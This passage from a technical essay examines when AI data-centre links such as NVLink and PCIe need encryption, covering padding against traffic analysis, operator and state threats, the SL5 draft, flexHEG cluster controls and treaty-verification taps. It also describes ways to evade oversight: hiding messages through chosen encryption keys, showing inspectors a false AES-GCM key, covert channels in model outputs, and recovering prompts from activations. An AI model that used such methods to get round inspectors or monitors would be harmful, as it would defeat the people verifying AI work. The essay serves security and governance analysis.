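The direct defence against traffic analysis is to make all traffic look alike. *Padding* adds dummy data so that messages of different lengths have the same size. Suppose one server reads three prompts of 600, 1,500 and 3,000 tokens and sends their KV caches to another server, at 327,680 bytes per token:

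| Method | Data sent | Compared with no padding | What an observer learns about length |
|---|---|---|---|
| No padding | 1.67 GB | 1.0 times | The exact length of each prompt |
| Round each up to 1,024, 2,048 or 4,096 tokens | 2.35 GB | 1.4 times | A range for each prompt |
| Pad all three to 4,096 tokens | 4.03 GB | 2.4 times | Only that each has at most 4,096 tokens |

Padding does not hide when each prompt arrived. To hide that, the server has to send data at a constant rate and fill every gap with encrypted dummy data. If a 400 Gb/s card carries 5 GB/s of real traffic on average and always sends at its full 50 GB/s, 90% of what it sends is dummy data. Limiting the card to a constant 10 GB/s reduces that share to half, but the cache of a 4,000-token prompt then takes 0.13 seconds to send instead of 0.03.

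The waste would be far greater on NVLink. If the example model writes 100 tokens per second for one user, each GPU sends about 0.46 GB/s. Keeping a 900 GB/s link constantly full would make more than 99.9% of its traffic dummy data. Real all-reduces would also slow down whenever they had to wait behind dummy packets. Nertney and Mandakolathur don't mention padding or dummy traffic. Their section on side channels covers the server's management controller and debugging ports.

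Padding adds less traffic for mixture-of-experts models. Suppose four experts receive 10, 20, 30 and 40 tokens. If the sender pads each batch to 40, it sends 160 tokens' worth of data instead of 100, and an observer learns only the largest number. *CipherGenome* reports that this method increased traffic to 1.38 times the original and reduced the classifier's accuracy from 54.9% to 8.9%, close to chance. A stricter form of padding removed the leak completely but increased traffic to 2.71 times the original.

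Padding has to disguise whatever the attacker measures. Against the processor-memory attack, Song and colleagues had the victim always touch the same amount of memory. With 64 MiB, a spy who retrained on the padded traffic still got 70% right, but with 256 MiB the spy did no better than chance. They did not measure how much the padding would slow a real service, and they warn that the victim's transfer speed can still reveal information.

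When a busy service processes many requests together, their traffic overlaps and an observer sees the total instead of each answer, which gives the service some protection. In Song and colleagues' tests, the observer could not separate even two simultaneous requests. The token estimate in *PAGE404* also assumed one request at a time. A tenant who serves only a few sensitive requests per hour has much less of this protection, but can add more padding because the links are mostly idle.

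## When a plaintext link is acceptable

The case for encrypting a link rests on four premises:

1. The link carries something worth stealing or altering.
2. Someone the tenant doesn't trust can reach the link.
3. Cheaper controls don't stop that person.
4. The tenant can bear the cost.

If any of these conditions fails, plaintext is a reasonable choice. The right choice can differ between two links in the same server, and between two tenants on the same kind of link.

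### What an eavesdropper would gain

Many tenants run open-weight models, which anyone can download, so an eavesdropper gains nothing by recording the weights. During inference, NVLink carries mostly activations, which are not readable text. A tenant might therefore conclude that NVLink needs no protection.

Using an open model does not make a plaintext link acceptable if users' prompts are private. Llama 3, for example, has about 128,000 possible tokens. An eavesdropper with the same model could run every candidate for the first token through the first layer, keep the one whose result matched the recorded activations, and repeat the process for the second token. This attack is inferred from how such models work and has not been demonstrated on NVLink. But the search is small enough for a single GPU, so an open model makes recorded traffic easier to read.

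If the model were secret, the eavesdropper couldn't run this search, but the recording would still contain results from inside every layer. Those results would probably make the model easier to copy than its final answers alone would.

Plaintext is easiest to justify for work that is public and takes little compute to repeat, such as running a published benchmark on a published model. A team that trains on public data and plans to publish its model has little to hide, but tampering could still corrupt its gradients and ruin the run.

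### NVIDIA's defence of plaintext NVLink

Hopper's Protected PCIe mode leaves NVLink in plaintext. In *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, someone who appears to work for NVIDIA gives three reasons why a physical attack would be hard:

- NVLink is proprietary, so an attacker may struggle to get a protocol analyser, an instrument that records and decodes a link's signals.
- The attacker would probably have to modify the circuit board to attach one.
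- The attachment might disturb the signal enough to slow the link or corrupt data, which the user might notice.

The same reply describes the mode as an explicit tradeoff between performance and security, made to meet customer demand.

The writer assumes, plausibly, that NVLink analysers are scarce. Nertney and Mandakolathur, by contrast, call PCIe analysers "quite common". NVLink analysers may not stay scarce, though. The NVBleed team has already worked out the packet format of early NVLink generations, and tapping DDR5 memory became far cheaper once researchers tried second-hand parts.

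The circuit board is a bigger obstacle to tapping. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) considered tapping accelerators so that inspectors could check compliance with a treaty. They judged that adding taps to NVLink would be very difficult, even with the owner's permission. However, inspectors would need taps throughout a cluster, while a thief might need to tap only one server.

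The chance of detection depends on how unusual a fault would look. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) estimates one unexpected hardware failure per 50,000 GPU-hours, based on Meta's training of Llama 3. At that rate, an eight-GPU server would fail about once in 260 days, so repeated errors would stand out. But the tenant would report them to the operator, whose technician might have fitted the tap.

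None of the studies on the memory-bus attacks describes a tap on NVLink, but that is weak evidence that a well-funded laboratory could not build one in private.

NVIDIA's three reasons also apply only to physical taps, not to an NVSwitch with altered firmware, so a tenant who accepts plaintext NVLink should insist on attestation of the switches. NVIDIA excludes "sophisticated" attacks, and an NVLink tap fairly counts as one when the attacker is a lone technician, but a state intelligence service has the resources for such attacks.

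### Easier routes than a tap

Attackers have many options besides intercepting traffic on the link. *Securing AI Model Weights*, the security company Irregular's summary of a report its chief executive co-wrote with RAND, counts 38 distinct ways to attack a model's weights.

An attacker can get information about tenants in several ways that need no special hardware. On one cluster that Nanos and colleagues tested, a single login key held by the provider gave root access to every server. At another provider, a monitoring key exposed all tenants' inference request counts and NVLink bandwidth, which an outsider would otherwise need a tap or a side channel to learn.

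A tenant with a limited budget should start with patches, closed management networks and correct partitions, which keep out neighbours and intruders. These measures don't remove the need for encryption, because they don't stop a dishonest operator, who controls them.

Confidential computing also blocks some of the easier attack routes, such as root access to the host, as long as the tenant doesn't put the provider's login key in its virtual machine. It does little against malicious code inside the virtual machine, so the tenant still needs secure containers.

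### How much cost is bearable

Petrie and Aarne guess that the burden of a safeguard in AI hardware becomes significant when it raises costs by 1–2% in typical cases, 5% if regulations require it, and 20% if it has high-level support. Well-tuned serving software on Blackwell loses about 1.5 to 3% of its throughput on long answers, which is near the threshold for typical cases. Training loses 10 to 19% or more, so a safeguard there would need a strong reason.

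Whether that price is worth paying depends on what a theft would cost. Suppose a tenant spends $10 million a year on GPUs and loses 3% of their output to encryption, or $300,000:

| Cost of a theft | Reduction in the yearly chance of theft that would justify encryption |
|---|---|
| $1 million | 30 percentage points |
| $100 million | 0.3 percentage points |
| $1 billion | 0.03 percentage points |

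These figures are illustrative. The chance of theft is hard to estimate, because a successful tap may leave no trace.

Encryption can also rule out some workloads, because confidential mode on current Blackwell servers does not support direct network transfers or in-switch addition. A service that fits on one server can run without these features. A training run across thousands of GPUs may not be practical without them, in which case the developer has to rely on controlling who can enter the building.

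### Renting whole servers from a trusted operator

A company that rents whole servers, trusts the operator and worries mainly about other customers can accept plaintext on the PCIe and NVLink links inside those servers, because other tenants have no direct access to those links. This holds only if the operator restored all firmware to a known state after the previous lease.

Plaintext InfiniBand between the servers is also acceptable as long as the partitions work. The company can run the standard listing tools to see whether other customers' machines are visible. On Ethernet, IPsec in the network card gives some protection if the operator misconfigures the partitions.

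The company should also consider who else it has to trust. Nanos and colleagues point out that every provider uses its own subcontractors, and a trustworthy operator may rent space in a building where other firms' technicians work.

Traffic between buildings needs encryption even if the tenant trusts the operator, because other companies may own the cables. According to a law firm's summary (*A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*), a draft from the US standards agency NIST warns that training across several sites relies on public networks, where attackers can intercept traffic or pose as one of the sites (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026, *AI Data Center Security Analysis*).

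### A tenant who distrusts the operator

In a white paper, the AI developer Anthropic explains that confidential inference can protect users' data, the model or both. A hospital might use it to keep the operator of a rented model from reading patients' records, while a developer might use it to keep the operator from copying the model's weights.

PCIe is the most urgent link to protect, because the operator can exploit it with software alone. The tenant's own programs need to encrypt and decrypt traffic between servers, using keys that the operator's network cards never hold.

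On Hopper, a tenant in confidential mode must either accept plaintext NVLink or use a single GPU. Protected PCIe, the plaintext option, is a reasonable choice for tenants who mainly fear intruders in the operator's software, as long as they also verify the switches. On Blackwell, a tenant whose model fits on one server has little reason to accept plaintext NVLink, because encryption is available and slows well-tuned serving software only slightly.

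Encrypting NVLink doesn't protect the server from the operator's technicians, because they could attack the memory bus instead, which is far easier than tapping NVLink. A tenant concerned only about technicians could therefore reasonably argue that NVLink encryption is pointless until processors protect their memory better. The argument doesn't apply to a compromised switch or to host software that misroutes traffic, because neither attack involves the memory bus.

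Nanos and colleagues report that frontier AI laboratories rent bare-metal clusters and generally give operators only read access to their own systems. This limits what the operator's software can do, but the operator's staff can still open the servers. A tenant that can't accept that risk needs hardware in a building it controls.

### Guarding frontier weights against a state

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, defines five security levels by the attackers a developer can withstand. *Security*, a talk by the director of a group working on the highest level, describes Level 1 as protection against amateurs, Level 3 as protection against criminal syndicates and insiders, and Level 5 as protection against a state that has made the developer a priority target. A plaintext link matters little at Level 1, but it already deserves attention at Level 3,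 because a technician who taps the link is an insider.

RAND did not think developers could reach the top level quickly. SecurityWeek reported in June 2024 that some of the necessary measures could take five years. One was hardware that decrypts weights for use but keeps the decrypted copy on the chip.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft from the non-profit SL5 Task Force, gives the most specific guidance on links. It assumes an attack comparable to one by 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. It requires servers that use the most sensitive weights to be in a *weight enclave*, an isolated network within a single building. All accelerators there must encrypt and authenticate everything they send over chip-to-chip links such as NVLink and UALink.

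Each accelerator must also cut off the host's access to its memory before it decrypts incoming data, and finish encrypting outgoing data before it restores that access. Link encryption alone would leave the data exposed to the host while it is unencrypted in the accelerator's memory.

The assumed attacker can recruit insiders and tamper with hardware before delivery, and so could still reach the links even though the building would have no outside network connection and the draft calls for shielded racks and vetted staff who work in pairs. NVIDIA's defence of plaintext is also much weaker against such an attacker, who could build an analyser and add a tap to the board at the factory.

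The draft also includes a cheaper control, a physical limit on how fast data can leave the enclave. It doesn't set a threshold, but at 32 KB/s, for example, stealing a 1 TB model would take about a year, while the enclave could still send about 8,000 four-byte tokens per second. The limit covers only the network, so an insider with a recorder on a plaintext link could still carry the weights out on a pocket-sized drive. Encrypting the links would make the recording useless without the keys.

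Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that current accelerators fall short. Blackwell relies on the processor's protected environment to isolate GPU memory and verify code, and commercial threat models exclude the physical attacks a state could carry out. For traffic between buildings, the draft requires two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the data. The draft has no such rule for links between accelerators, where a developer using NVLink depends on NVIDIA alone.

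The Task Force wants developers to be able to reach Level 5 by 2028 or 2029. It urges them to press chipmakers for new hardware protections now, because these take years to develop.

Official guidance is less advanced. Guo and Tomlinson describe their draft as groundwork for later guidelines and leave buildings, supply chains and staff to other work. The agenda for NIST's July workshop (NIST, 2026) included talks on the SL5 draft, a RAND standard for Level 3 and a government framework for AI data centres.

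Encrypted links would not protect everything a state might want. A later RAND report extends the organization's security levels to algorithmic insights, the techniques behind AI progress. These are harder to contain than weights because they are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's knowledge.

### Using encryption to control which chips work together

Some governance proposals would use encrypted links to limit what an accelerator's owner can do with it. In 2025, Petrie and Aarne described flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG), which would let AI developers prove they were following agreed rules. Each accelerator would have a guarantee processor to check that the rules were followed and a secure enclosure to reveal or respond to tampering. In the strongest version, all data entering or leaving the accelerator would pass through the guarantee processor's hardware.

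The devices would form a cluster in these steps:

1. The developer declares which devices will send data to which others.
2. Each guarantee processor asks an outside authority to approve its recipients, possibly with limits on time or bandwidth. In a decentralised version, it looks up their public keys in a local table instead.
3. The processor generates a random AES-GCM key for the data that its accelerator will send.
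4. It encrypts this key with each approved recipient's public key and sends it to them.
5. The recipients decrypt the key, check the sender's approval if the rules require it, and use the key to read incoming data.

Encrypted links would protect model weights from eavesdroppers and also enforce a limit on the size of the cluster. If an agreement limited a training run to 1,000 chips, the authority that approves chips could refuse to approve any more. An unapproved chip could still receive the packets, but it couldn't decrypt them.

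Each sender uses one key for all its recipients, so a cluster of 10,000 devices needs 10,000 keys instead of about 50 million for every possible pair. This arrangement also prevents two senders from repeating each other's nonces. However, a compromised recipient could forge messages from any sender whose key it holds. Petrie and Aarne suggest that senders occasionally sign a record of their past messages with a private key, which would expose the forgeries. Switches that add up values would need their own guarantee processors.

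The control works only if it covers every path. One of the faster options in the proposal is to modify the network card, which mainly handles traffic between servers, so GPUs in the same server could still bypass it by exchanging data over NVLink. Building the system into accelerators would close this gap, but Petrie and Aarne's estimates imply that the new chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from when a manufacturer started work to displace older ones in frontier development. They also think states could probably defeat the best current enclosures.

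An authority that approves clusters could also abuse its power by blocking legitimate work. Petrie and Aarne propose using open-source designs that outsiders can audit, and requiring several parties chosen in advance to approve rule changes.

### When inspectors need to read the traffic

Other proposals for verifying AI treaties depend on reading traffic, which encryption makes harder. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that countries might jointly monitor data entering and leaving data centres, to reduce the risk that someone moves model weights improperly. It leaves the details to other work.

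Baker and colleagues propose taps on traffic inside the cluster. A tap on a 100 GB/s connection would fill a 1 TB drive in ten seconds, so it would record only random samples. Inspectors would rerun parts of the recorded work on computers that both sides had secured and compare the results with the developer's declaration. Proving that a cluster ran only the declared program is still an unsolved problem.

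Baker and colleagues propose two ways to resolve the conflict with encryption. If the hardware allows it, the developer could disclose some keys, but only to chips the developer oversees. Otherwise, the developer could stop using confidential computing in regular operation.

Disclosing keys is better than using plaintext links because the links stay encrypted for everyone else, but NVIDIA's GPUs may not allow it. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that the hypervisor cannot access the keys protecting virtual machines and GPU memory, and that the system destroys those keys when the virtual machine shuts down. Giving up confidential computing would expose the traffic to the insiders and foreign intelligence services that the SL5 draft is meant to stop.

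Cankaya and colleagues avoid most of the conflict by placing their taps where the data centre connects to the outside world. Incoming traffic is usually decrypted there before it travels on to the servers. The tap sends inspectors only a cryptographic hash of the data, and the developer keeps the originals. Inspectors can later pick hashes at random and demand the matching data, which a separate secure facility checks without showing it to them. If the developer misreported a fraction *p* of the records, *k* random checks would catch at least one false record with probability

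1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With 0.1% of records false, 3,200 checks would succeed 96% of the time.

If the internal traffic is encrypted too, the tap hashes the ciphertext and the developer stores the session keys. The checking facility can decrypt the records after the sessions end, so the links never have to carry plaintext. The stored keys need strong protection because a spy who has recorded the traffic could use them to read it.

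Cankaya and colleagues warn that a developer who chose the keys freely could use them to hide messages. For example, it could try keys until the first byte of the ciphertext matched a secret byte it wanted to send out. They suggest generating the keys by a "coin flip", so that neither side can choose them alone. Each side commits to a random number before seeing the other's, both reveal their numbers, and the key is the XOR of the two. If the developer picks 1011 and the inspectors pick 0110, the key is 1101.

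Fixed keys would also prevent a dishonest developer from passing off the wrong key to inspectors. The formula for the AES-GCM tag lets a sender who knows two keys choose one block so that the same tag is valid under both. The developer could then show inspectors the wrong key, and authentication would still succeed. This attack follows from the formula, but Cankaya and colleagues do not discuss it.

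Taps at the data centre's boundary are meant to stop the results of a secret training run from getting out. They cannot directly detect the run itself, and even keeping its results inside is difficult. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a developer with 200,000 GPUs could hide about 40 Mbit/s of data in small variations in the models' answers, enough to send out a 1 TB model in under three days. They propose closing this channel by making the models' calculations exactly repeatable, and leave taps on internal links to future work.

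Inspectors could also measure the chips instead of reading their traffic, which wouldn't require decrypting any link. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses recordings of the electric current supplied to an NVIDIA H200, some made during training runs hidden within a declared service that answers users' requests.
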